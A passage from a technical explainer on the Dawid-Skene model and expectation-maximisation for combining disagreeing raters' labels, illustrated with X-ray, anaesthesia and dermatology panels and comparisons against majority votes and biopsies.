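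Estimates of exactly zero cause a different problem. Suppose a dermatologist marks the spoke-wheel pattern on eight images, and the majority agrees every time. The M-step then estimates that this dermatologist never raises a false alarm. In the next E-step, every image the dermatologist marked gets a posterior of exactly 1, because the term for the pattern being absent is multiplied by zero. The M-step again finds no false alarms, and no later round can change the estimate. Eight images are far too few to show that a dermatologist never raises false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues calculate their starting tables, they raise any entry below 0.000001 to that value, which at least lets the algorithm move away from zero. Bayesian priors deal with the problem more thoroughly.

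### The mirror solution

More than one solution reaches the highest likelihood, because the class names are interchangeable. If we swap the names of the two classes in the X-ray example, so that "positive" means a normal lining, the prevalence becomes 94.6% and reader 1's sensitivity and specificity become 1.1% and 23.5%. With these values, the three readers nearly always give the wrong answer, but the solution fits all eight counts exactly as well as the original. With the anaesthetists' four grades there are 24 equivalent solutions, one for each way of ordering the names.

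Labels alone can't show which version is right, however many there are, so the analyst must add an assumption. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the raters are better than random, meaning that each one's sensitivity and specificity average more than 50%. Starting from the majority vote builds in a similar assumption, because it names each class after the label most raters gave. A run from a random start may well end in the mirror solution, so it's worth checking the sensitivities before using the labels.

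Dermatologists should normally pass this test, but they might not on a set of unusually deceptive images. Cino and colleagues' panel agreed with the true labels only slightly more than chance on the hard images, and EM could not have detected this.

### Checking the answer with a formula

With exactly three raters and two classes, EM isn't necessary. Pepe and Janes derived a *closed form*, a set of formulas that gives the estimates directly from the counts. It is useful for checking an EM program and shows where the estimates come from.

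The derivation starts from how often two readers both say yes. Write p₁ for the share of films that reader 1 called positive, and p₁₂ for the share that readers 1 and 2 both called positive. If the two readers' labels had nothing to do with each other, p₁₂ would equal p₁ × p₂ on average. The difference is their covariance, cov₁₂ = p₁₂ − p₁p₂. If their errors are independent, the only reason for them to agree beyond chance is that both respond to the true state of the film, and the covariance is

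cov₁₂ = ρ(1 − ρ) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ is reader 1's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect reader has d = 1, and a reader who guesses has d = 0. Multiplying two of the three covariances and dividing by the third makes the other readers' accuracies cancel:

C₁ = cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = ρ(1 − ρ) × d₁²

So reader 1's accuracy follows from how strongly reader 1 agrees with each colleague, compared with how strongly the colleagues agree with each other. Given the prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity are

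sensitivity = p₁ + √(C₁(1 − ρ)/ρ)

specificity = 1 − p₁ + √(C₁ρ/(1 − ρ))

The prevalence comes from all three readers together. Score each label as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtract that reader's average, multiply the three results for each film, and take the mean over all films. This is the three-way central moment. V is that moment divided by the square root of the product of the three covariances, and

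ρ = ½ ± √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²))

Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends on V alone, but the algebra gives at least a partial one. Each reader's d appears once in the three-way moment and once in the square root, so the accuracies cancel and leave V = (1 − 2ρ)/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which depends only on the prevalence ρ. The two signs correspond to a prevalence below and above one half. Jaffe and colleagues derived an equivalent formula in which the sign of V determines which one applies. If V is positive, the condition is present in fewer than half the cases, so the minus sign applies.

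The plus sign inside the square root of the 2005 working paper's prevalence formula is a misprint, since it would always give a prevalence above 100% or below zero. The paper's main text also scales C₁ differently from its appendix. The formulas given here follow from the appendix's derivation and reproduce the published X-ray estimates.

For those films, p₁ is 88/1,692, or 0.0520. The covariances are 0.02362 for readers 1 and 2, 0.02871 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.02315 for readers 2 and 3, so C₁ = 0.02362 × 0.02871 / 0.02315 = 0.0293. The three-way moment is 0.01556 and the square root of the product of the covariances is 0.00396, so V is 3.93. The prevalence is ½ − √(¼ − 1/19.4), or 0.054, and reader 1's sensitivity is 0.052 + √(0.0293 × 0.9455/0.0545), or 0.765. Both match the estimates that Walter and Irwig obtained by maximising the likelihood numerically.

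The covariances also explain why reader 2 comes out worst. Readers 1 and 3 agree with each other more strongly than either agrees with reader 2, so the formula gives reader 2 a lower accuracy, even if the stronger agreement comes from shared mistakes. Pepe and Janes write in the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when the errors are not independent.

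With four or more raters, each group of three gives slightly different estimates. Jaffe and colleagues combine the estimates from all the groups by least squares and suggest the result as a starting point for EM.

### How much each vote counts

The E-step is really a weighted vote. To see the weights, take the logarithm of the odds that a case is positive. The product then becomes a sum, which starts from the log odds of the prevalence, ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and each rater adds a *log likelihood ratio*:

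a yes adds ln( sensitivity / (1 − specificity) )

a no adds ln( (1 − sensitivity) / specificity )

A likelihood ratio compares how often a rater gives a given answer when the condition is present with how often they give it when the condition is absent. If the total log-odds are above zero, the posterior probability of the condition is above 0.5.

Suppose half of all cases are positive, so the log-odds start at zero. An expert with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% says yes, which adds ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Two weaker raters, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 65%, say no, which subtracts 0.62 per rater. The total is about 1.71, or odds of 5.5 to 1, which gives a posterior of about 0.85. EM would therefore favour a positive label even though most of the raters said no. Five of the weaker raters would have to say no to outweigh the expert.

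In this panel the weighted vote always matches the expert's label, so it is right 95% of the time, while the majority vote is right about 85%. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their weights are equal and the two methods give identical labels.

Prevalence can also change the result. If only 5% of cases are positive, the log-odds sum starts at −2.94, which fully cancels the expert's yes, and the same three votes give a posterior of 0.22. The X-rays are a similar case. The weights from the fitted model are below.

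| | Weight of a yes | Weight of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | +4.25 | −1.44 |
| Reader 2 | +2.90 | −1.00 |
| Reader 3 | +4.32 | −1.37 |

A yes counts for about three times as much as a no, because these readers miss thickening far more often than they report it when it is absent. Reader 1's yes (+4.25) outweighs the noes from readers 2 and 3 (−2.37 together). The posterior stays below 0.5 only because thickening is rare, which contributes −2.85. If the same three readers assessed a group of workers with a prevalence above about 13%, EM would classify these films as positive despite the majority vote.

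This matters when a collection of images has many more cancers or rare signs than a clinic would see, because the same votes can then lead to different labels. The version of EM also matters, because the one in *Spectral Methods meet EM* assumes that all classes are equally common. Putting the final X-ray error rates into that version's E-step would give a lone yes from reader 1 a posterior of 0.87 instead of 0.27.

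In the anaesthetists' data, EM overruled a majority in a disputed case. Four of the seven readings put patient 36 in grade 3 and three in grade 4, but Dawid and Skene's calculation gave grade 4 a probability of 100%. Zhao and colleagues call this "unrealistic and suspicious". The anaesthetists used grade 4 least and agreed unanimously on it only for patient 11, so there was very little evidence about how well any of them recognised it. Zhao and colleagues' own method gave grade 3 a probability of 73%. Their method averages over the raters in its E-step, whereas Dawid and Skene's multiplies the raters' evidence, so the less extreme probability is partly due to the different model and not to a better reading of the same data. Still, it seems right to distrust a probability of 100% when the readings split four to three and the grade is rare.

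### Does the weighting help in practice?

This weighted vote would minimise the average number of mistakes if an evaluator knew the prevalence and every rater's true error rates, and if the errors were independent. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the Dawid-Skene model as an approximation to that ideal rule, with error rates estimated by EM instead of counted against true answers. Whether the model beats a majority vote therefore depends on how much the raters' error rates differ and how well those differences can be estimated from the data.

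The gain can be large when raters differ a lot in accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 yes-or-no items and 12 raters. Five were experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were mediocre, and two were right at most half the time. With three, five or seven votes per item, the Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than the majority vote. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points without the two worst raters, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as the radiologists did. But the simulation favoured Dawid-Skene because its raters made their errors independently, as the model assumes.

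Zhang and colleagues' five datasets are a harder test because real people supplied the labels. When EM started from the majority vote, it had a lower error rate than the majority vote alone on all five.

| Labelling task | Raters | Majority vote errors | EM errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
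| Dog breeds | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

These were crowd workers, and some were presumably careless. A panel of trained dermatologists probably varies less, so the gain from weighting them is likely to be smaller.

A small panel also makes the weights hard to learn. In the example with one expert and two weaker raters, the expert would agree with each colleague on 63.5% of cases, and the colleagues would agree with each other on 54.5%. EM has to identify the expert from that nine-point difference. With 100 images, each percentage typically varies by about five points by chance, so EM could easily give the most weight to the wrong person. A majority vote avoids this risk because it weights all raters equally.

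*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from 11 language models, uses the majority vote partly for this reason. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting outperformed more complex models when 10 to 20 fairly good raters labelled each item, because the complex models fitted noise. Another reason is that majority voting is easy for anyone to understand and needs no settings.

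The weights can be misleading even with unlimited data if the model is wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case with two types of item and two groups of raters, where a single fixed table of error rates doesn't describe each rater. The majority vote's error rate falls exponentially there, while the Dawid-Skene error rate falls polynomially at best, which is much slower. Something similar could happen on a dermatology panel if some members were good at pigmented lesions and others at rashes, and one model had to cover both.

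Since the majority vote takes seconds to calculate, an evaluator can run both methods and look at the images where the results differ. If there are few, another dermatologist can review them. If there are many, it's worth checking whose votes EM favoured and how many cases that rater's estimated accuracy is based on.

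## Dermatology results: EM labels compared with majority votes and with biopsy

Silva-Clavería and colleagues calculated both EM labels and majority votes from the answers of four dermatologists, who independently marked seven dermoscopic patterns as present or absent in each of 204 images. Primary care doctors around Seville had taken these images and sent them to a hospital for a remote opinion. The same four dermatologists also labelled 1,230 images for training an AI system. Of these, 588 showed at least one sign of basal cell carcinoma, 577 showed only a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines that counts against a diagnosis of this cancer), and 65 showed none of the seven patterns.

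### Agreement on the cancer, disagreement on its signs

The dermatologists agreed closely about which lesions were basal cell carcinomas. The paper's results section reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.9079 for the diagnosis, but the abstract reports 0.990. The lower figure is probably correct, because Cohen's kappa averaged 0.9075 over the six pairs of dermatologists.

They agreed much less about the signs. The last two columns average the published kappas for pairs of dermatologists.

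| Pattern | Fleiss' kappa, all four | Average among dermatologists 1, 2 and 3 | Average between dermatologist 4 and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching vessels | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Ulceration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Blue-grey ovoid nests | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Multiple blue-grey globules | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Maple-leaf areas | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Spoke-wheel | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
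| Pigment network | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Dermatologist 4 accounts for much of the disagreement. Any two of the other three differed on fewer than one of the seven patterns per image on average, while dermatologist 4 differed from each of them on about 1.9. But dermatologist 4 wasn't an outlier on every pattern. On ovoid nests, this dermatologist agreed with the others at least as well as they agreed with each other, and on the spoke-wheel pattern all four disagreed.

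The oddest result concerns the pigment network, the one sign that rules out basal cell carcinoma. Dermatologist 4 agreed with the others about which lesions were cancers, but hardly at all about which had a pigment network. Perhaps dermatologist 4 didn't record the network on lesions that were obviously something else. Under the rule that Matas and colleagues later used, a lesion with only a pigment network and a lesion with no pattern are both "not basal cell carcinoma", so the omission wouldn't change the diagnosis. If so, the low kappa reflects a difference in how the dermatologists filled in the form, which would appear in the Dawid-Skene model as poor sensitivity.

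EM can at least handle a rater who is unreliable about one sign but not another. Silva-Clavería and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates the probability of each pattern separately, so it could give dermatologist 4 less weight on the pigment network and still give the same person full weight on ovoid nests.

### What the match on 200 of 204 images means

The EM labels and majority labels matched on 200 of the 204 images, where a match allows one of the seven patterns to differ. Two dermatologists matched on 128 images on average. The EM and majority labels differed in an average of 0.25 patterns per image, or only 51 of the 1,428 labels (3.6%), while two dermatologists typically differed on about 284. The four unmatched images have 28 labels in total, so many of the 200 matching images must also contain a difference. Judging by the published standard deviation, a little over 40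 of them do.

EM and majority voting were bound to agree more often than two dermatologists do, because both start from the same four answers. Suppose four raters choose every label by tossing a coin. Any two of them will agree on about half the labels, but two majority votes that differ only in which rater breaks ties will agree on about three-quarters. Consensus does smooth out the outliers, as Silva-Clavería and colleagues conclude, but it would do the same with random labels, so the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that either set of labels is correct.

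The match does limit how much EM could have raised or lowered accuracy on this panel. The difference from majority voting is at most 3.6 percentage points in either direction, reached only if EM's labels are correct in all 51 disputed cases or wrong in all of them.

Where EM and the majority vote differ, the EM label usually matches dermatologist 1's. Dermatologist 1's labels differ from the majority labels in 114 places and from the EM labels in 89. Every label is a yes or a no, so wherever the two methods differ, dermatologist 1 matches exactly one of them. The published distances therefore imply that dermatologist 1 matches EM on 38 of these labels and the majority vote on 13. The most experienced dermatologist broke ties in the majority vote, but the paper doesn't identify that person. If it was dermatologist 1, then on those 38 labels EM agreed with dermatologist 1 against all three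 colleagues. If it was someone else, many of the 38 may have been two-two splits, and overruling a tie-breaker is much less drastic than overruling three dermatologists.

### One network, two sets of labels

Silva-Clavería and colleagues then trained the same neural network twice, with the same settings, on the 1,230 training images. One version learned from dermatologist 1's labels and the other from the EM labels. The two versions gave identical answers for all seven patterns on only 55.5% of the test images. They differed in one pattern on 31.7% of images and in two or more on almost 13%. (The published counts add up to 180 test images for every pattern, not 204, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

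The largest difference was over ovoid nests. The EM-trained version reported them on 28 images where the version trained on dermatologist 1 did not, and the reverse happened on six. If both versions were equally likely to report nests, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.0003 by McNemar's test. For branching vessels the split was 17 to seven, with a probability of 0.066. The paper treats both differences as significant, but the second probability is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

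The choice of labels therefore seems to change the network's output, although it may not account for all of the disagreement. Training usually involves some chance, for example in the order of the training images, so two networks trained on identical labels can also disagree. Repeating the training with the same labels would have shown how often this happens. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ovoid nests, because the difference there was strongly in one direction.

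We can't tell from these results which labels are better. The EM-trained version is better if dermatologist 1 overlooked faint nests that the others saw, but worse if the others mistook globules for nests. A biopsy can't settle this, and scoring both versions against the EM labels would favour the one trained on them. Silva-Clavería and colleagues report that "the AI tool" was 96.7% accurate for the diagnosis and 82% accurate for the patterns, but they don't say which version they mean or whose labels they scored it against.

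### The 91 biopsies

Biopsy results were available for 91 of the 204 lesions. All four dermatologists had labelled all 91 as basal cell carcinoma, and biopsy confirmed 88. The *positive predictive value*, the share of positive calls that are correct, is 88/91, or 96.7%. With so few lesions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%.

This is good evidence that when four dermatologists all call a lesion like these a basal cell carcinoma, it very probably is one. It doesn't show how many cancers they missed, because only lesions that all four called basal cell carcinoma had biopsy results. Sensitivity calculated from these 91 lesions would be 100% (88 of 88) and specificity would be 0% (none of three), but both figures are meaningless because the dermatologists gave the same answer for every lesion.

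The biopsies don't help in choosing between EM and the majority vote either. When all four dermatologists say yes, both methods produce a yes label, so both would have the same 88 successes and three failures. No reweighting of the votes could have corrected those three failures, because all four dermatologists misjudged the lesions. Comparing the methods would require biopsies of lesions on which the dermatologists disagreed.

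### What the 2026 system's scores rest on

Matas and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, published a larger system in May 2026. It classifies a lesion as basal cell carcinoma or not, names the patterns it detects, and produces a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the classification. They trained and tested it on 1,559 images by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a fifth of the images for testing. Four dermatologists labelled the patterns on 1,089 of these images, and EM combined their labels. A specialist outlined the patterns on another 334. The remaining 136 images came from a public archive and showed non-cancerous lesions, mostly moles.

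The headline results rest on quite different labels.

| Published result | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|
| Precision of 0.32 to 0.97 for individual patterns | Mainly EM labels from four dermatologists |
| At least one pattern found in 99% of cancers | Mainly the same EM labels |
| 90% accuracy for cancer or no cancer | A diagnosis that a fixed rule derives from the pattern labels |
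| Average heat-map value of 0.57 inside the marked areas and 0.16 outside | One specialist's outlines on 334 images |

Matas and colleagues call biopsy the accepted ground truth for diagnosing basal cell carcinoma, but they report no biopsy results for the hospital's lesions. The 90% therefore measures the system's agreement with diagnoses inferred from the dermatologists' readings of the same images. The 136 archive images came with their own diagnoses, but none was a basal cell carcinoma, so they can't show whether the system detects this cancer.

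Deriving the diagnosis from the patterns also lets small labelling errors add up, because one false pattern can be enough to label a harmless lesion as a cancer. Suppose EM wrongly marks each of the six patterns as present on 2% of harmless lesions without a pigment network, and that these errors are independent. Then about 11% of those lesions will have at least one false pattern and be labelled as cancers.

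The results are much weaker for the individual patterns than for the diagnosis. *Precision* means positive predictive value, and *recall* means sensitivity.

| Pattern | Images with the pattern | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 557 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Branching vessels | 455 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Ulceration | 385 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Ovoid nests | 333 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Maple-leaf areas | 244 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
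| Multiple globules | 191 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Spoke-wheel | 178 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

These figures imply that the system found about 117 of the 191 images with multiple globules and also reported globules on about 250 images labelled as having none. Its accuracy for this pattern was 80%, lower than the 88% that a system would achieve by never reporting globules.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The three patterns with the lowest precision (globules, maple-leaf areas and spoke-wheel) are also among the four on which the earlier panel agreed least. The fourth, the pigment network, has the highest precision, and the earlier disagreement on it came almost entirely from dermatologist 4. But the three patterns with the lowest precision are also the rarest, and rarity alone lowers precision. Matas and colleagues also tried two larger networks, whose average accuracy on the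 patterns was 77% and 78%, compared with 82% for the small one. Either noisy labels or too few images would explain the lower accuracy.

Matas and colleagues argue that the individual scores matter little, because a dermatologist needs only one pattern to recognise the cancer. By that criterion the system succeeded in 99% of cancers. The criterion is lenient, because the cancers in this collection show up to 2.3 of the six patterns each on average, which usually gives the system more than one chance. A system that reported every pattern on every lesion would score 100%. On lesions with no pattern, the system correctly reported none only 73% of the time. The 99% is also not an ordinary accuracy, because the same row of the results gives a recall of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.88, and accuracy always lies between those two.

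One pattern may be enough for a diagnosis, but an explanation should also be true. When a doctor reads that a lesion has multiple globules, the description is wrong about two times in three, according to these labels.

The heat maps were evaluated against one specialist's outlines, so this part of the evaluation again depends on a single expert, and another dermatologist might have drawn the outlines differently. The published averages of 0.57 and 0.16 are for images that the system classified correctly. On the images it got wrong, the average inside the outlines fell to 0.33. The system therefore tends to focus on the areas that this specialist marked, especially when its diagnosis matches the label.

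### Voting rules on lesions with known diagnoses

Neither of these studies can show whether weighting the raters produces better labels than counting them equally, because that comparison requires lesions whose diagnosis is known independently of the votes.

*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) compared voting rules on 1,511 such images. The raters, 315 users of a phone app, sorted the lesions into seven diagnoses. More than half were medical students, and about 65% had no experience in dermatology. Each image received 21 to 25 votes. Microscopic examination had confirmed the cancers, while some of the benign labels came from follow-up visits or expert consensus.

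The users also classified practice images with known answers, and Hasan and colleagues used those results to set the weights.

| Voting rule | Accuracy | 95% interval for the gain over a plain vote, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 78.2% | – |
| Weight each rater by practice accuracy | 79.6% | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| One confusion matrix shared by all raters | 77.7% | −1.3 to 0.2 |
| A confusion matrix for each rater | 79.0% | −0.2 to 1.8 |
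| A confusion matrix for each rater, plus prevalence | 79.4% | 0.1 to 2.2 |

The last rule uses the same formula as the E-step of the Dawid-Skene model, but its error rates came from known answers, whereas EM has to estimate them from the votes. Users with too few known answers were given the group's average matrix. Even with known answers, weighting gained only 1.2 percentage points. When all seven diagnoses counted equally, regardless of how rare they were, the gain was half a point and not clearly different from zero.

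Simple weights did slightly better than full confusion matrices, perhaps because a seven-by-seven table is hard to estimate for a single rater. The individual matrices without prevalence changed the label on 6.0% of images, or about 91, but produced only about 12 more correct labels. Most of the changes must have been corrections offset by new errors, or have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Combining individual matrices with a panel of only the four best raters for each image gained 2.3 points. That gain is probably overstated, because Hasan and colleagues picked this combination as the best of many on the same test images.

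Adding raters improved accuracy far more than weighting them did. A single vote was right 56.9% of the time, eight votes 74.9% and the full set 78.2%. Hasan and colleagues cite an average of 74.7% for individual dermatologists. A panel of four dermatologists starts with much higher accuracy than these users, so it has less to gain from extra votes, but adding a fifth dermatologist might still help more than a more sophisticated way of combining four opinions.

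Pooling opinions helps professionals too. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer* describes a study of 16,029 diagnoses by 102 dermatologists and other medical professionals. The researchers tested the majority vote and a quorum rule, which accepts a diagnosis once a set number of raters have made it. A quorum of two out of five, for example, would catch more cancers than a majority vote but raise more false alarms. EM can have a similar effect when it gives one yes more weight than two noes.

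Unlike these studies, EM has no known answers to measure raters against, so it relies on the idea that a rater who agrees with the others is probably more accurate. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested that idea on 40 dermatologists who had judged whether each of 108 lesions was a melanoma. A panel of pathologists had examined tissue from every lesion, and 27 were melanomas. The dermatologists who agreed most with their colleagues were usually the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). In this and three other datasets, 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to pick out the better raters.

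This works only if the colleagues are right more often than not. If a colleague is right half the time and errors are independent, a good dermatologist and a poor one both agree with that colleague on 50% of yes-or-no cases, so agreement cannot distinguish them. If the colleague is usually wrong, the better dermatologist agrees less often. Kurvers and colleagues also found in the real data that agreement did not identify the more accurate dermatologists on lesions that the majority had misjudged.

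By this reasoning, dermatologist 4 on the Seville panel was probably less accurate than the others about most of the patterns. That is only a guess, because Kurvers and colleagues tested melanoma diagnosis, and dermatologists may share misunderstandings about what counts as a maple-leaf area that they don't share about melanoma.

The importance of weighting also depends on how much the raters differ in skill. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, which covers general medicine, cites earlier research in which equal weights worked well when the raters were about equally accurate. In the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, which describes a study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses, Ralf Kurvers says it makes more sense to rely on the best diagnostician if the raters' abilities differ too much. EM should be most useful between these two situations.

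Neither equal nor unequal weights help much when most of the panel is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tried to deal with this by asking dermatologists both to judge whether each of 80 lesions was benign or malignant and to predict how their colleagues would vote. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than the panel predicted. If 60% say benign but the panel expected 75% to say so, the rule picks malignant. The reasoning is that people who know something unusual about a case often expect to be outvoted, while those who miss it expect everyone to agree.

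This rule had a higher kappa with the true diagnoses than a majority vote or either of two rules based on the dermatologists' confidence, but the test used only 80 images. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the rule's advantage over the majority vote was statistically significant only 40% of the time. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) develops the idea into a full probability model that also estimates each person's expertise across questions and allows for most people being wrong about a particular question. Both methods need a prediction from every dermatologist for every image, so neither can be used on existing labels collected without predictions.

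## Adapting the model to many diagnoses, few labels and unequal cases

For a yes-or-no question, the Dawid-Skene model has two error rates to estimate for each rater. A choice among K diagnoses gives it many more. Each rater's confusion matrix then has K rows, one for each true diagnosis. The entries in a row must add up to 100%, so K − 1 of them are free to vary. That makes K(K − 1) unknowns per rater, the same count as in *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining ratings from AI judges. R raters and the K − 1 free prevalences bring the total to

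(K − 1)(RK + 1)

The formula gives 174 for four dermatologists choosing among seven diagnoses. For the six dermatologists and 419 conditions in Stutz and colleagues' study, it gives 1,051,270, before accounting for the ranked lists the dermatologists wrote.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of ways to combine labels, notes that the number of labels required grows at least as fast as R × K². At one label per unknown, each of the six dermatologists would have to diagnose about 175,000 images. Seven diagnoses require far fewer labels, but errors on rare diagnoses are still hard to estimate. If a diagnosis makes up 2% of 1,000 images, the model has only 20 images to estimate six error probabilities for each rater. A mistake that a rater makes 5% of the time would appear about once in those 20 images.

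### Whether more images would help

Even unlimited images don't always determine the raters' error rates. Three raters are enough for a yes-or-no label and can be enough for a longer list of diagnoses. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) builds on a 1977 theorem by Kruskal. For three raters, the theorem guarantees a single solution, apart from the names of the classes, if every confusion matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the other rows.

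A dermatologist who labels angiokeratomas exactly as if they were hemangiomas has two identical rows and fails this condition. A dermatologist who never uses one of the labels also fails it, and this must be common with 419 labels to choose from. Others on the panel can sometimes compensate, but if none of them can tell two diagnoses apart, more images won't separate them.

Three yes-or-no answers also aren't enough to estimate more than two hidden classes. Dividing a sign into "clear", "faint" and "absent", for example, would mean estimating 11 unknowns from seven independent facts.

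The general proofs for longer lists use the answers of three raters at a time, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. With 419 conditions, a table of all possible triples of answers has about 74 million cells, while a table of pairs has about 176,000. Ibrahim and colleagues worked with pairs because they are much easier to estimate, but this approach requires a near-perfect specialist for each class.

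### Simpler models and what they give up

Most remedies cut the number of unknowns.

| Model | Unknowns | 7 diagnoses, 4 raters | 419 conditions, 6 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confusion matrix for each rater | (K − 1)(RK + 1) | 174 | 1,051,270 |
| Separate yes-or-no model for each diagnosis | K(2R + 1) | 63 | 5,447 |
| One confusion matrix shared by all raters | K² − 1 | 48 | 175,560 |
| One accuracy per rater and diagnosis | RK + K − 1 | 34 | 2,932 |
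| Diagnoses merged into three groups | 2(3R + 1) | 26 | 38 |
| One accuracy per rater | R + K − 1 | 10 | 424 |

Silva-Clavería and colleagues estimated each of their seven dermoscopic patterns separately, which requires 63 unknowns for four dermatologists. Treating every combination of patterns as its own class would require 65,151. But separate models ignore the links between signs, so their results may contradict each other. For example, a rule might classify a lesion as a basal cell carcinoma if it shows a cancer pattern and no pigment network. Of three equally reliable dermatologists, A sees branching vessels and no network, which implies cancer under this rule. B sees both vessels and a network, and C sees neither, which both imply no cancer. Voting on each sign separately gives vessels present and network absent, so the combined label is cancer even though two of the three dermatologists'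 answers imply otherwise. For diagnoses that exclude each other, separate models can also label one lesion as both a melanoma and a mole, or as neither.

Merging categories removes many disagreements. Dermatologists who disagree on whether a lesion is a hemangioma, a pyogenic granuloma or an angiokeratoma still agree that it is benign. But merging also loses detail and puts easy and hard cases in the same class. A rater may recognise nearly every typical basal cell carcinoma but miss many melanomas that lack pigment, so a single sensitivity for "cancer" depends on the mix of cancers in the sample.

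Giving each rater a single accuracy requires even fewer parameters, but for a yes-or-no label it forces sensitivity and specificity to be equal. That would be badly wrong for the radiologists who looked for pleural thickening, whose yeses should have counted about three times as much as their noes. It would also hide a difference among the five dentists Pullin and colleagues describe, who looked for cavities on X-rays. Four were better at recognising healthy teeth than decayed ones, and the fifth was better at recognising decayed ones.

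A compromise is to give each rater one accuracy per diagnosis and spread the mistakes evenly over the other diagnoses. This makes a melanoma as likely to be mistaken for acne as for a mole. Pullin and colleagues compared this model with full confusion matrices on the anaesthetists' data, by estimating how well each would predict a patient's grades when fitted without that patient. They write that the simpler model did slightly better, but in their printed results the full model is ahead by 11.7 points on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 3.2. The printed results make more sense, because most of the anaesthetists' mistakes were off by one grade rather than spread evenly.

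A confusion matrix shared by all raters still captures which diagnoses they commonly confuse, but it cannot give better raters more weight. On the skin images of Hasan and colleagues, this approach did no better than a plain vote, even with error rates taken from known answers.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one confusion matrix shared by all raters and a separate matrix for each. The model estimates an average matrix and how far raters typically differ from it, then pulls each rater's estimates towards the average, most strongly for raters who have labelled few cases. Pullin and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison in which partial pooling generally predicted better than the original model. But a panel of four gives only four examples of how much raters vary, so the strength of the pull is uncertain. Pooling could also hide a real difference, such as dermatologist 4's unusual answers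 about the pigment network.

### Adding prior information

A *Bayesian prior* states what error rates are plausible before the model sees the labels. In the R package rater, the default prior acts roughly like eight imaginary cases of each class, of which the rater got 60% right. Suppose a rater recognises a rare sign in all ten images that truly show it. If those ten images were known, simple counting would give a sensitivity of 100%, while the prior gives

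(10 + 4.8) / (10 + 8) = 82%

After 100 correct answers out of 100, the estimate would be 97%. The prior therefore matters most for rare signs, and it stops the estimates from sticking at exactly 0 or 1. With flat priors, finding the best-fitting values gives the same answer as Dawid and Skene's EM, according to the Stan manual.

The choice of prior can matter a lot with a small panel. Stan's suggested prior for a yes-or-no label has the same effect as adding five right answers and one wrong one, so the same ten successes would give an estimate of 94%. An evaluator can fit the model with both priors and see which labels change.

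Neither default suits a very long list of diagnoses. Pullin and colleagues warn that 60% accuracy is an optimistic assumption with about a hundred categories. Stan's prior gets stronger as the list grows. Few real datasets could outweigh it at 419 conditions, where it would count as much as about 1,465 imaginary cases of each condition for every rater, 71% of them diagnosed correctly.

The rater package also reports how uncertain the estimates are. By default it draws thousands of plausible sets of error rates and averages over them, instead of keeping the best-fitting set. For the first anaesthetist, the 80% interval for the probability of correctly grading a grade 1 patient is 81% to 92%. Pullin and colleagues found that the best fit gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than averaging did, and they recommend averaging.

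Users can set a different prior for each rater. The prior could come from a dermatologist's record on biopsied lesions, although these aren't typical of the lesions seen in a clinic.

### Cases that differ in difficulty

In all these models, a rater is equally likely to err on every case of the same class. But a large ulcerated tumour is easier to recognise than a faint early one, and when several dermatologists miss the faint one, the basic model treats their errors as independent.

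Psychologists have long dealt with this in exams, where both students and questions vary. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, applied exam models to labels whose correct answers are unknown. In the simplest one,

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

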